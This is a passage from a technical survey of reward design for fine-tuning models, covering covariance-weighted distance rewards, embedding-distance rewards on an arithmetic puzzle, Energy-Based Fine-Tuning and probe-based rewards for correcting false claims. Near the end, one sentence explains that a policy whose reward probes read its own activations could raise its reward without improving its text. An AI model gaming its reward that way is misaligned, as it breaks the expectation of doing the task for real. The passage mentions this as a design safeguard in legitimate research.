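With λ = 1 and σ² = 4, the good answers have a standard deviation of 2 and the best weight is 1/8 = 0.125. The table compares this weight with a smaller and a larger one. The last column gives the share of good answers that fall within the central 95% of the policy's outputs.

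| Weight u | Policy's variance | Average log-likelihood | Good answers within the policy's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | −2.91 | nearly 100% |
| 0.125 | 4 | −2.11 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4.57 | 51% |

The weight u = 1, which gives the plain squared distance, produces a policy that is far too narrow. Its variance is 0.5, while the variance of the data is 4, so about half of the good answers lie outside the range that holds nearly all of the policy's probability.

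### Mahalanobis distance and reverse KL

In several dimensions, Σ⁻¹ replaces 1/σ². The squared Mahalanobis distance (ŷ − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ŷ − y) gives less weight to deviations in directions where the data vary more. The optimal reward is −λ/2 times this squared distance.

Suppose λ = 1 and the good answers have variance 4 in one coordinate and 0.25 in another, with no correlation. The weights are then 0.125 and 2. An error of 1 adds 16 times as much to the distance in the second coordinate as in the first, but an error of one standard deviation adds 0.5 in either.

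The matrix also accounts for correlations. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, good answers nearly always deviate in both together. An output that is 1 too high in both loses about 0.5 reward, while one that is 1 too high in one and 1 too low in the other loses 10. Multiplying the vectors by Σ^(−1/2), which is called whitening, and then taking the ordinary distance gives the same result. Methods that match average features also use whitening.

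The weights of individual directions matter only if the policy's variance can differ between directions. Benechehab and colleagues also solve the case where the policy must have the same variance in every direction. In that case, only the sum of the diagonal entries of U affects the likelihood, so many weightings give the same likelihood.

Let q(ŷ | x) be the density of good answers to x at ŷ. The optimal reward, averaged over the good answers to x, equals λ log q(ŷ | x) plus a constant. Adding λ times the policy's entropy makes the inner objective a constant minus λ · KL(policy ‖ data). Likelihood training minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(data ‖ policy).

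The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters when the policy cannot match the data exactly. KL(data ‖ policy) is large if the policy gives very low probability to answers in the data, while KL(policy ‖ data) is large if the policy often produces outputs that are rare in the data. If good answers form two clusters and the policy can form only one, the likelihood objective favours a wide distribution that covers both, but the reverse divergence favours one that covers a single cluster. In the Gaussian case, the policy can match the data perfectly, so both objectives have the same best solution and differ only in how training reaches it.

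### Two algorithms

The formula requires Σ, which a developer does not know. Benechehab and colleagues offer a simple algorithm with no outer loop. It computes the covariance of all the labels in the dataset, multiplies its inverse by λ/2 and trains the policy on the resulting reward.

In the formula, Σ is the covariance of good answers to the same input, but this estimate uses the covariance of all labels, which also includes differences between inputs. Suppose y equals 3x plus noise with variance 4, and x is spread evenly between −5 and 5. The variance of x is 8.33, so the labels have a variance of 9 · 8.33 + 4 = 79. With λ = 1, the algorithm sets u to 0.0063 instead of 0.125, and the best policy under that reward has a variance of 79 instead of 4. A developer could reduce the error by first fitting a model of the average answer to each input and then measuring the covariance of the residuals.

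The other algorithm finds the weights by gradient ascent on the likelihood. This requires computing how the trained policy would change if the weights changed slightly. Retraining for every small change would be slow, and backpropagating through the whole inner training run takes a lot of memory. Implicit differentiation needs only the end point of training. The gradient of the inner objective is zero there and must remain zero when the weights change, which determines how the policy changes.

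In one dimension, the condition is −u + λ/(2v) = 0. If u rises slightly, v has to fall to keep the sum at zero, and differentiating gives dv/du = −2v²/λ. With λ = 1 and u = 1, the policy's variance v is 0.5, so dv/du = −0.5. If σ² = 4, the slope of the likelihood with respect to v is (4 − 0.5)/(2 · 0.25) = 7. The slope with respect to u is therefore 7 · (−0.5) = −3.5, so gradient ascent lowers the weight u. The slope reaches zero at u = 0.125.

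For a neural network, the same condition becomes a linear system with one equation per policy parameter. Benechehab and colleagues solve it approximately with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method. This algorithm doesn't require Gaussian data or an estimate of Σ, but the inner training must come close to an optimum before each update of the distance weights.

### Synthetic data

They first generated data that met their assumptions about the labels, with noise of equal size in every direction. The policy was a neural network that predicted a mean and a variance for each input, so it was more flexible than the one in the proof.

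Training on the optimal reward gave almost the same likelihood curve as direct likelihood training, but the errors in the policy's mean and variance shrank faster. In one plotted example, likelihood training first made the policy's distribution much wider and then narrowed it, while the optimal reward moved it straight towards the target. With the plain squared distance, the likelihood collapsed for some values of λ because the variance shrank towards zero. This fits the formula v = λ/(2u), which gives a best variance of only 0.05 at u = 1 and λ = 0.1.

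They also ran implicit differentiation on this problem with a single weight, starting from u = 1. After 100 updates to the weight, each with 50 steps of policy training, the weight was close to its theoretical value. Because that value was already known, the experiment verifies the algorithm, but its 5,000 policy steps offer little guidance on how much compute the method would need for large models.

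### Tabular classification

The classification experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained from scratch on two public datasets, one on credit-card default and one on poker hands. Accuracy and AUC are both given as percentages. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Training | Credit default, accuracy | Credit default, AUC | Poker, accuracy |
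|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 79.8 | 70.5 | 48.6 |
| Reward, unweighted distance | 75.5 | 57.7 | 38.2 |
| Reward, weights from label covariance | 82.0 | 71.3 | 52.4 |

The weighted reward came first on every measure and the unweighted one came last, but the unweighted reward is a rescaled version of the ordinary accuracy reward. Each label is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the squared distance between two labels is 0 if the classes agree and 1² + 1² = 2 if they differ. The unweighted reward is therefore 0 for a correct prediction and −2 for a wrong one, which is the accuracy reward multiplied by 2 and shifted down by 2. So in this experiment, training on the ground-truth reward did worse than likelihood training.

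With only two classes, U cannot penalize one kind of mistake more than the other, because the difference between a wrong prediction and the label is always (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and every U gives those two vectors the same penalty. So on credit default, the weighted reward is also the accuracy reward with a different constant. Its 6.5-point advantage over the unweighted version must come from the size of the penalty relative to the entropy term, or from other details of training. A developer using an accuracy reward could adjust the relative size of the penalty in the same way by changing λ.

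Poker has more than two classes, so the relative weights can matter. Because the coordinates of a one-hot vector always add up to 1, their covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. With the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, the penalty for confusing two classes that make up shares p and s of the data is (λ/2)(1/p + 1/s). The sum in brackets is 4.5 for shares of 50% and 40% and 52 for shares of 50% and 2%, so the penalty is over eleven times as large when one of the classes is rare.

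This could help a policy that would otherwise ignore rare classes, but the gain is modest in absolute terms. About half of all five-card poker hands have no pair, so if the dataset has the same proportions, a policy that always predicts that class would score about 50%.

### Predicting the motion of a simulated robot

In the remaining experiment, a dynamics model predicted the next state of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from its current state and action. Gaussian predictions suit this task because the outputs are vectors of real numbers. Benechehab and colleagues used three datasets collected from controllers of different skill. The columns below show averages over the three datasets, and lower is better in both. Negative log-likelihood evaluates the whole predicted distribution, while squared error evaluates only its central prediction.

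| Training | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 4.74 | 0.56 |
| Reward, unweighted distance | 2.05 | 5.81 |
| Reward, weights from label covariance | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Reward, weights from implicit differentiation | 1.99 | 2.16 |

Direct likelihood training achieved clearly higher likelihood on all three datasets. The outer problem also chooses the reward by likelihood, so even a perfect solution could at most match the optimum of direct likelihood training. The reward uses the same U for every input, which may partly explain the remaining gap. The best policy under such a reward has the same variance everywhere (λ/(2u) in one dimension), whereas the variance of a model trained on likelihood can differ between states.

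Training with any of the three rewards, including the unweighted distance, gave less than half the squared error of likelihood training. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on squared distance, and little from the weights. The covariance weights gave a higher squared error than the unweighted distance on every dataset, but they improved the likelihood. This agrees with the theory, since the weights control the spread of the predictions. Implicit differentiation did better than the covariance estimate on both measures. The experiment only tested prediction, so we don't yet know whether any of these models would help a controller run faster.

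### A test of forgetting

In the doctoral thesis *Model-based Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Benechehab (2026) tests whether a reward learned from labels also reduces forgetting, using the same toy problem as Shenfeld and colleagues. A small network first learned to label digits as even or odd and to recognise types of clothing. It then trained on the digits alone, using SFT, a ground-truth reward for the right parity, or a reward learned from the SFT labels. The learned reward preserved about as much accuracy on clothing as the ground-truth reward, and both preserved more than SFT.

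How far this result extends depends partly on how the labels are encoded. A distance computed on parity alone gives all five even digits the same score and is equivalent to the ground-truth reward, whereas one computed on the ten separate digits would reward only the digit in the dataset. Benechehab lists a forgetting test with language models as future work.

### Language models on an arithmetic puzzle

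To apply the idea to text, a developer embeds the output and the reference answer with a frozen model and computes the weighted distance between the two embeddings. The workshop paper *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning* (Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO with this reward matched GRPO with a ground-truth reward on a reasoning task.

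The language-model experiments, which the thesis describes in detail, use the Countdown task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 93, 78 and 46 and the target is 61, one solution is 93 − (78 − 46). The dataset has 30,000 questions, each with a worked solution and a final expression. The ground-truth reward is 1 for a correct equation that uses all the numbers and 0 otherwise.

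Benechehab trained four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 400 steps with eight rollouts per prompt. To save memory, training changed only small added matrices, about 0.1% of each model's parameters. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. Each model wrote its reasoning and then its final expression between answer tags. The embedding model EmbeddingGemma encoded only that expression, and the covariance of the reference expressions set the weights of the distance.

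On 10,000 held-out questions, the embedding reward reached about the same accuracy as the ground-truth reward at all four model sizes. The thesis presents these results as curves, with accuracies of very roughly 12–18% for the smallest model and 50–55% for the largest. For those two models, all the curves lie within a few percentage points of each other, which leaves little room for a good reward to outperform a mediocre one.

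The unweighted distance reached the same level. The experiment therefore supports using embedding distance as a reward on this task, but gives no evidence that learning the weights from the data improves the reward.

The success of either distance is surprising, given how poorly embeddings handle numbers. The expression 93 − 78 + 46 is also correct, but it loses some reward because it differs from the reference. The expression 93 − (78 + 46) is wrong, since it equals −31, but it differs from the reference by only one symbol, so an embedding may well place it closer. Part of the improvement may have come from skills that an embedding can detect, such as giving a complete expression with the right numbers before the limit of 1,024 tokens. Rollouts may also have often repeated the reference expression exactly, in which case the distance is zero and the ranking is right. Counting how often the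 distance ranked a wrong expression above a correct one would help to separate these explanations.

On the smallest model, Benechehab also varied the embedding model and the text it encoded. EmbeddingGemma and RoBERTa gave better accuracy than MiniLM, the small embedder that Wang, Wong and Belkin had used with some success on open-ended requests. RoBERTa had done badly when Wang, Brahman and colleagues used it to compare instructions, so an embedder that works well for one task may work poorly for another.

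Encoding the whole output, including the reasoning, worked much worse than encoding only the final expression. Two solutions can reach the same expression through different reasoning, and most of their text is reasoning. This limits the method to tasks where the part that matters is short and easy to extract. Such tasks often have a verifier too, as Countdown does.

The language-model experiment had no SFT baseline. The dataset includes full worked solutions, so SFT could have learned from much more text than the distance reward, which used only the final expressions. Benechehab lists comparing with SFT on tasks without a verifier as a next step, along with translation and creative writing.

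### How much of the theory applies to text

The one-dimensional result concerns only the size of the weight, and GRPO removes that size, including the factor λ/2, when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the theory, the size of the reward is set so that the policy's answers vary as much as good answers do. Under GRPO, the KL penalty and the length of training determine how much they vary. This may matter little for a puzzle, where accuracy is the goal, but more for writing tasks with many good answers.

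The division does not remove the relative weights. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, a rollout that is off by 2 in the first coordinate has a squared distance of 4, and one that is off by 1 in the second has a squared distance of 1. The unweighted reward therefore gives them advantages of −1 and +1. Their weighted distances are 0.5 and 2, so the weighted reward gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The weights can thus reverse an update, though any such reversals did not noticeably change the final accuracy in the Countdown experiment.

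A developer can keep the size of the reward by leaving out the division. *Output-Space Search* (2026), which trains a language model to reach chosen positions in the space of a frozen encoder, turns off GRPO's reward scaling to preserve the geometry of its distance-based reward. A large distance then produces a larger update than a small one, and the size of the reward again affects its weight relative to the KL penalty.

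The weights are the only difference between this method and a fixed embedding reward. Without them, if the embedding model scales its vectors to length 1, the method gives exactly the same advantages under GRPO as cosine similarity.

Text also breaks the Gaussian assumption. Good answers to one prompt can form separate clusters, and squared distance favours the point between them. Suppose half of the good answers have an embedding of −1 and half have +1. An output at 0 is at a squared distance of 1 from each, so its average reward is −1 when u = 1. An output at +1 is at a squared distance of 0 from half of them and 4 from the other half, so its average reward is −2. The middle point scores better although no good answer lies there. For an advice question, it could be a vague reply halfway between two sound recommendations. Minimising the reverse KL tends to settle on one cluster, but only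 if the reward equals the log-density of the actual data, which squared distance provides only when the data are Gaussian.

This problem is harder to see when a dataset has one reference answer per prompt, but it remains. The policy uses the same parameters for similar prompts, so it still averages over their different reference answers.

The covariance estimate is also a problem for varied datasets. Reference answers to unrelated prompts differ mainly in subject, and the inverse covariance gives the lowest weight to the directions that vary most. An output that drifts off the subject may therefore lose less reward than it would under the plain distance, while a small difference in a direction that rarely varies reduces the reward more. This could be useful if that direction encodes negation or a wrong number, but it could equally encode punctuation, and the covariance of good answers can't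 distinguish the two. Cao's negated sentences supplied this information because they included examples of bad answers.

Directions with very little variance get very large weights, so a small error in estimating their variance changes the reward a great deal. If one direction has a variance of 0.01 and another 0.00001, the second gets 1,000 times the weight. A common remedy is to add a constant to every variance before inverting it. Adding 0.001 reduces the ratio of the weights from 1,000 to about 11. A larger constant makes the distance closer to the unweighted one, so the developer has to choose how far to trust the estimated variances.

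The language-model experiments used the formula for the weights, although solving the outer problem directly would avoid the covariance estimate. Implicit differentiation would require training the language model close to an optimum before each change of the weights, and U has 295,296 separate entries when the embedding has 768 coordinates. Solving the outer problem directly would also score each reward by the likelihood of the reference answers, so the chosen reward may reflect the mismatch between token likelihood and the quality of a whole text.

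## Matching the average features of reference answers

Most rewards described so far score a rollout by comparing it with one reference answer. Suppose 70% of the good replies to a request are brief and 30% are detailed. A brief reply matches the reference more often, so the policy gets the highest average reward by always replying briefly.

*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, EBFT, that trains the policy so that the average embedding of its outputs approaches that of the reference answers. EBFT scores each rollout together with the rest of its group. If the embedding separates brief replies from detailed ones, the policy should learn to give both in the same proportions as the reference answers.

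### Why one reference answer per prompt is enough

Write φ(y) for the vector of features that a frozen network computes from a prompt and an output y. For a given prompt, let m be the average of φ(y) over the policy's outputs and t the average over good answers. The feature-matching loss is the average over prompts of

L = ‖m − t‖².

Most datasets have only one reference answer g per prompt, so t is unknown. EBFT therefore replaces ‖m − t‖² with ‖m − φ(g)‖². Its average over the good answers to a prompt is ‖m − t‖² + V, where V is the variance of the good answers' features. Training cannot change V, so the two losses have the same gradient on average.

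Suppose 70% of the reference replies are brief, with features (1, 0), and 30% are detailed, with features (0, 1), so t = (0.7, 0.3). A policy that is always brief has m = (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.18 from t. Its squared distance from a single reference is 0 in 70% of cases and 2 in the other 30%, which averages 0.60. A policy with the right mixture has a squared distance of 0 from t and an average squared distance of 0.42 from a single reference. For both policies, the difference between the two distances is V = 0.42.

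This argument holds only if the training data includes different good answers to the same prompt, or to prompts that the policy treats alike. If a prompt always appears with the same answer, the loss for that prompt is lowest when the policy reproduces that answer's features.

V also weakens one of the arguments for the method. Jelassi and colleagues show that an SFT model's single-reference loss rises with completion length, and they attribute the rise to the model drifting away from real text. But they also prove, under mild assumptions, that V never falls as completions get longer, so even a perfect model's loss could rise. Comparing models at the same length avoids this problem, and EBFT had the lowest loss at every length they plotted.

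### The alignment and diversity terms

Multiplying out ‖m − φ(g)‖² gives ‖m‖² − 2m·φ(g) + ‖φ(g)‖², and the last term does not depend on the policy. Making an output y slightly more likely moves m towards φ(y). Up to a constant that is the same for every output, this lowers the loss in proportion to 2φ(y)·φ(g) − 2φ(y)·m. EBFT uses that quantity as the reward and estimates m from the other rollouts in the group. With n rollouts, the reward for rollout j is

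rⱼ = 2φ(yⱼ)·φ(g) − (2/(n − 1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ φ(yⱼ)·φ(yₖ).

The alignment term, 2φ(yⱼ)·φ(g), rewards similarity to the reference, much as the plain cosine does. The diversity term subtracts twice the rollout's average similarity to the other rollouts in its group.

To reduce noise, EBFT then subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from rollout j's reward as a baseline. Rollout j affects the other rewards through their diversity terms, so EBFT recomputes them without rollout j. Unlike GRPO, EBFT does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

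In a group of three rollouts with a brief reference, (1, 0), the factor 2/(n − 1) is 1, so the diversity term is the sum of a rollout's dot products with the other two. If two rollouts are brief and one is detailed, each brief rollout gets 2 − (1 + 0) = 1 and the detailed one gets 0 − (0 + 0) = 0. The table gives the results for other groups.

| Rollouts | Reward, brief | Reward, detailed | Advantage, brief | Advantage, detailed |
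|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 brief, 2 detailed | 2 | −1 | +4 | −2 |
| 2 brief, 1 detailed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 brief | 0 | none in group | 0 | none in group |

In a group of three rollouts, a copy of the reference gets a reward of 2 if it is the only copy, 1 if there are two, and 0 if all three are copies. The cosine reward would give every copy 1 regardless of the other rollouts. When two replies are brief and one is detailed, the brief reference no longer changes the policy. If the reference were detailed, each brief reply in the same group would get an advantage of −2 and the detailed reply would get +4.

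Let s be the share of brief replies in the data across many prompts, and let q be their share in the policy's outputs. The average reward is 2(s − q) for a brief reply and 2(q − s) for a detailed one. With s = 0.7 and q = 0.9, these rewards are −0.4 and +0.4, so training makes brief replies less common until q falls to 0.7.

A policy can match the average features and still produce the vague compromise that squared distance favours. If good answers are split evenly between embeddings of −1 and +1, a policy that always produces 0 has the right average. Adding the square of the embedding as a second feature would distinguish this policy from the good answers, since the average square is 1 for the good answers and 0 for the compromise. Jelassi and colleagues note that only the true distribution minimises the loss if the features are rich enough. A few thousand features are far too few for text,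 so a policy could match every average and still differ from the data.

### The link to energy-based models

In apprenticeship learning, roboticists have long trained a robot's policy to match the average features of an expert's behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the justification. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, then a gap of 0.1 between the robot's and the expert's averages changes the expected reward by at most 0.1, even if the weights are unknown. The guarantee fails when quality is not a weighted sum of the features, which seems likely for programs.

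The word "energy" comes from energy-based models, which Dai and Du (2026) survey in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. An energy-based model assigns each output y an energy E(y) and a probability proportional to exp(−E(y)), so low energy means high probability. A residual energy-based model multiplies an existing distribution by exp(−E(y)).

*Matching Features, Not Tokens*, the paper on EBFT in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, connects the two ideas. With a KL penalty added to the feature-matching loss, the best policy is

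π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(−χ·φ(y)),

where π₀ is the starting policy and χ is a vector that depends on the prompt. This is a residual energy-based model with the energy χ·φ(y). If the starting policy is brief 90% of the time and the data require 70%, the odds must fall from 9 to 2.33. An energy of 1.35 for a brief reply and 0 for a detailed one does this, because exp(−1.35) is about 0.26.

The formula has the same form as π₀ · exp(r/β), the best policy under an ordinary reward r with a KL penalty. Feature matching therefore acts like training on a reward that is linear in the features, although EBFT never computes χ. The experiments used no KL penalty, so the formula describes a method closely related to the one tested.

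### The feature network and whitening

The feature network is a frozen copy of the policy, made before training. It processes the prompt and the completion together. EBFT joins the last token's activations from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the network's depth into one vector with thousands of coordinates.

EBFT then whitens these vectors so that large features do not dominate the dot products. It averages φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the rollouts for a prompt to get a matrix Σ, and multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2). EBFT computes a new matrix for each prompt from the policy's rollouts, whereas the Mahalanobis reward used a matrix computed from the reference answers across the dataset.

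The theoretical case for whitening starts from the fact that minimising the SFT loss also minimises KL(data ‖ policy). When the two distributions are close, this divergence is about half the χ² divergence. For example, if the data split 55:45 between two answers and the policy splits 50:50, the KL divergence is 0.00501 and half the χ² divergence is 0.00500.

The χ² divergence is the largest value, over all functions f, of twice the difference between f's average on the data and its average on the policy's outputs, minus the average of f² on the policy's outputs. Restricting f to weighted sums of the features gives a lower bound. For a single feature with weight w, a gap d between its two averages, and a mean square v on the policy's outputs, the expression is 2wd − w²v. Its maximum, at w = d/v, is d²/v, the squared gap after whitening. Whitened feature matching therefore minimises a lower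 bound on the χ² divergence, which SFT also approximately minimises.

In practice each group has four rollouts, too few to determine Σ, which has thousands of rows. Σ therefore has no inverse, so EBFT uses the pseudo-inverse. Jelassi and colleagues show that if different rollouts have linearly independent feature vectors, the dot product of any two is exactly zero after whitening. The diversity term therefore penalises only exact repeats, not paraphrases, however close their meaning. The term is 0 for a rollout that occurs once, 1.33 for one that occurs twice and 2 when all four are identical.

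Whitening also changes the alignment term. Suppose the closest approximation to φ(g) that one can build from the four rollouts is x₁φ(y₁) + x₂φ(y₂) + x₃φ(y₃) + x₄φ(y₄). If the rollouts all differ, the alignment term for rollout j is

2xⱼ / √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²).

Weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 give alignment terms of 1.70, 0.85, 0.28 and 0.57. Weights ten times smaller give the same values, so a group that has little in common with the reference can receive rewards as large as one that nearly reproduces it. GRPO's division has a similar drawback. Without the square root, the alignment term was too small beside the diversity term and accuracy improved only moderately, so the researchers added it. They acknowledge that the procedure no longer minimises an explicit loss when whitening is used.

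### Eight-token rollouts

EBFT samples short continuations rather than whole answers. It cuts a training text at regular intervals, treats everything before each cut as a prompt, and samples four continuations of each prompt. The text's own continuation is the reference. In the coding runs, the cuts were eight tokens apart and the continuations eight tokens long, so a 1,024-token text gave 127 prompts. For translation, the cuts were two tokens apart and the continuations four tokens long.

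An attention mask restricts each continuation to its own prefix and its own earlier tokens. The policy can then produce the next token of every continuation in a single pass and complete them all in eight passes. The feature network also processes the continuations together.

This supplies many rewards per text, but it limits what the policy can learn about recovering from its own mistakes, because every rollout starts from a real prefix. If the policy has a 1% chance of drifting from familiar text at each token, 92% of eight-token rollouts never drift, compared with 13% of 200-token outputs.

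### Coding with unit tests

Jelassi and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. The RLVR runs used GRPO with eight complete solutions per question and a reward for passing all the unit tests. EBFT did not use the tests. They added the SFT loss to EBFT's loss with a weight γ of 0, 0.03 or 0.1.

The table shows averages over three benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP, which use Python, and MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval into eight other languages. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The next two columns give the chance that one random sample passes the tests and the chance that at least one of 16 does. Cross-entropy is the SFT loss per token on held-out reference solutions, so lower is better.

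| Training | Greedy | One sample | Any of 16 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.715 | 0.338 |
| SFT | 0.483 | 0.455 | 0.728 | 0.289 |
| RLVR | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.749 | 0.389 |
| EBFT | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.771 | 0.207 |
| SFT, then EBFT | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.190 |

EBFT and RLVR reached about the same accuracy. EBFT led by 1.3 points with greedy decoding, while RLVR after a round of SFT had the best single-sample score. EBFT did better on both Python benchmarks, and RLVR did slightly better on the other languages (0.531 against 0.524). These are each method's best results from a search over nine combinations of settings for EBFT, four for SFT and two for RLVR. EBFT's small lead over RLVR could easily come from its larger search.

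EBFT's lead over SFT is larger. SFT raised the HumanEval score from 0.348 to 0.457 but made the model worse on MBPP and on the other languages, so its average did not change. EBFT beat the original model on all three.

The biggest differences are in cross-entropy. A loss of 0.207 means a typical probability of 81% per token of a reference solution, compared with 75% after SFT and 46% after RLVR. The RLVR policy's high cross-entropy shows that it has moved a long way from the distribution of the data. Its programs aren't necessarily worse, because they can pass the tests without resembling the references.

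Surprisingly, EBFT reached a lower cross-entropy than SFT, even though SFT minimises that loss directly. This is partly because the best EBFT runs included the SFT loss. Cross-entropy was about 0.21 with that loss included (γ = 0.1) and about 0.25 without it (γ = 0), still below SFT's 0.289. The researchers attribute EBFT's advantage to the link between whitening and the χ² divergence. The SFT settings may also have been poor. Joshi and colleagues found that SFT results depend heavily on learning rate and batch size, and the EBFT paper's search tried only two values of each.

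EBFT takes a lot of compute. One epoch on the coding data took about 36 hours, with code the researchers describe as under-optimised. RLVR took about 28 hours on two H100 graphics processors, and SFT took half an hour on one.

### Raw code and translation

The researchers next trained the same model on 40,000 Python files that came without questions or tests, so they could not use RLVR. Averaged over HumanEval and MBPP, greedy accuracy was 0.473 before training, 0.504 after SFT and 0.548 after EBFT. This experiment is closer than the previous one to the situation that rewards built from examples are meant for.

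However, the two trained models had almost identical losses on held-out code. Cross-entropy was 0.501 for SFT and 0.499 for EBFT, and feature-matching loss was 0.321 for SFT and 0.320 for EBFT. A better match to the average features therefore cannot account for EBFT's 4.4-point lead. Cleaner output may account for some of it. In the examples the researchers chose to print from the question-and-answer runs, the SFT model sometimes kept writing after its solution or stopped in the middle of a function, while the EBFT model produced complete programs.

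For translation, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 human-translated sentence pairs. The baseline they called RLVR used reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward, although BLEU cannot verify a translation. The table gives scores from COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality, for greedy outputs on three test sets.

| Training | News and general text | Reddit comments | Film and TV subtitles |
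|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.747 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
| BLEU reward | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.684 |
| SFT, then BLEU reward | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| EBFT | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.700 |
| SFT, then EBFT | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.708 |

EBFT's advantage over SFT comes almost entirely from the Reddit comments, whose typos and slang are unlike the training sentences. The policy trained on BLEU after SFT had the highest BLEU score, 0.195, compared with 0.185 for EBFT after SFT. Beating a BLEU reward is also a modest achievement, since Jiang and colleagues found such a reward worse than SFT on open-ended requests. The translation results favour EBFT over word overlap, but the experiments did not include a comparison with a ground-truth reward.

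In one of the printed translations, the BLEU-trained policy turned "no more available rooms" into "more rooms", while EBFT kept the negation. The researchers class EBFT's French translation of "What a way for spring training to end" as clean, though it adds a reference to happiness.

### Larger models

The researchers set γ = 0 and repeated the coding experiment on three sizes of Qwen2.5, each with a frozen copy of itself as the feature network. Greedy accuracy on HumanEval rose from 0.35 to about 0.49 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.37 to 0.60 for the 3-billion one and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the 7-billion one. This shows that EBFT still improves a 7B model, but not whether it still outperforms SFT at that size, because the only comparison is with each model before EBFT training.

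### How much does the diversity term contribute?

Jelassi and colleagues also multiplied the diversity term by a factor α of 0, 0.5 or 1. At α = 0, the reward depends only on similarity to the reference, so it closely resembles the cosine reward that Zhang and colleagues used for Tibetan.

Without the SFT loss, the diversity term clearly mattered. Cross-entropy rose during training at α = 0 and α = 0.5 but fell at α = 1. Accuracy was also lower at α = 0, more so on translation than on coding. With the SFT loss at γ = 0.1, cross-entropy fell about equally fast for all three values of α, and downstream scores barely differed. Adding some SFT loss to a similarity reward may therefore give much of the benefit of the diversity term more simply.

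### Does the embedding need to capture meaning?

In further coding runs, the researchers changed the feature network and measured accuracy on HumanEval. The largest drops came from removing whitening and from averaging the activations over all tokens instead of using those at the last token. Replacing the 1.5B feature network with a 7B one made little difference. Replacing its trained weights with random ones lowered accuracy only modestly.

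A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still assigns different vectors to different continuations, and continuations that share tokens in similar positions tend to get similar vectors. Its features are in effect a scrambled record of which tokens appear where. If such features produce most of the improvement, most of the gain does not depend on the embedding capturing meaning.

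The design makes this result less surprising. All four rollouts share a long prefix with the reference and add only eight tokens each, so a continuation with the same meaning will often have many of the same tokens. The whitened diversity term checks only for identical rollouts, and random features are enough to detect those. The result also fits the small gap that Hwang and colleagues found between exact-match and cosine rewards on short continuations.

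A direct test would keep EBFT's sampling but replace the features with the fraction of tokens that match the reference. If accuracy stayed the same, developers could drop the feature network and save the compute it uses. Meaning could well matter more in translation or in complete answers, where good outputs share fewer words, but the random-weight experiment covered only code.

### Related work on matching distributions

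*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward that depends on the whole group. It sorts outputs into categories and trains the policy to produce each category in a target proportion, for instance to make synthetic data more varied. The developer chooses the proportions, so the method needs no reference answers. If a feature vector has a 1 for the output's category and 0 elsewhere, EBFT's loss is the squared distance between the policy's proportions and the target proportions, as in the example of brief and detailed replies.

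They show that earlier work corresponds to squared distance, and they derive rewards for other measures, including KL divergence. The choice of measure matters for rare categories. If a category should make up 1% of outputs and the policy never produces it, the squared distance can be only 0.0002, while KL(target ‖ policy) is infinite.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) measured the distance between policies' complete chat responses and demonstrations on eight features. It did not test EBFT, since its policies learned from a discriminator trained on 4,000 demonstrations. The distance shrank most clearly for Qwen2.5-3B, on two datasets, and only a little for Gemma 3-4B. The discriminator could still distinguish all three policies' responses from the demonstrations.

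All the EBFT results above come from the team that developed the method. In the Microsoft talk *New fine-tuning of language models*, Lara and Domingo-Enrich report that the company already uses EBFT internally to fine-tune models, but they give no results from that work.

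## Training a scorer on labelled examples and demonstrations

EBFT scores outputs with a fixed formula. A developer can instead train a classifier to estimate how likely an output is to be good, and use its score as the reward. The classifier needs both good and bad examples. Reference answers provide only good ones, so the developer has to find or make the bad ones.

### A probe trained on labelled claims

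The simpler case is a dataset with both kinds of label. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims, using probes as the reward. A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, provided the labels by picking out the factual claims in Gemma's long answers and checking them through web searches.

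One probe learned to find the claims and another to estimate the probability that each was false. When that probability is high, the policy receives its claim again in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimate whether a retraction or a correction has dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by the original Gemma's scores for legibility and for staying on topic.

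During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, the policy could raise its reward by changing those activations without improving the text.

The full system samples 32 responses to each flagged claim and inserts the best one into the answer. It reduced false claims by 58%:

- 10 points came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place;
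- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves;
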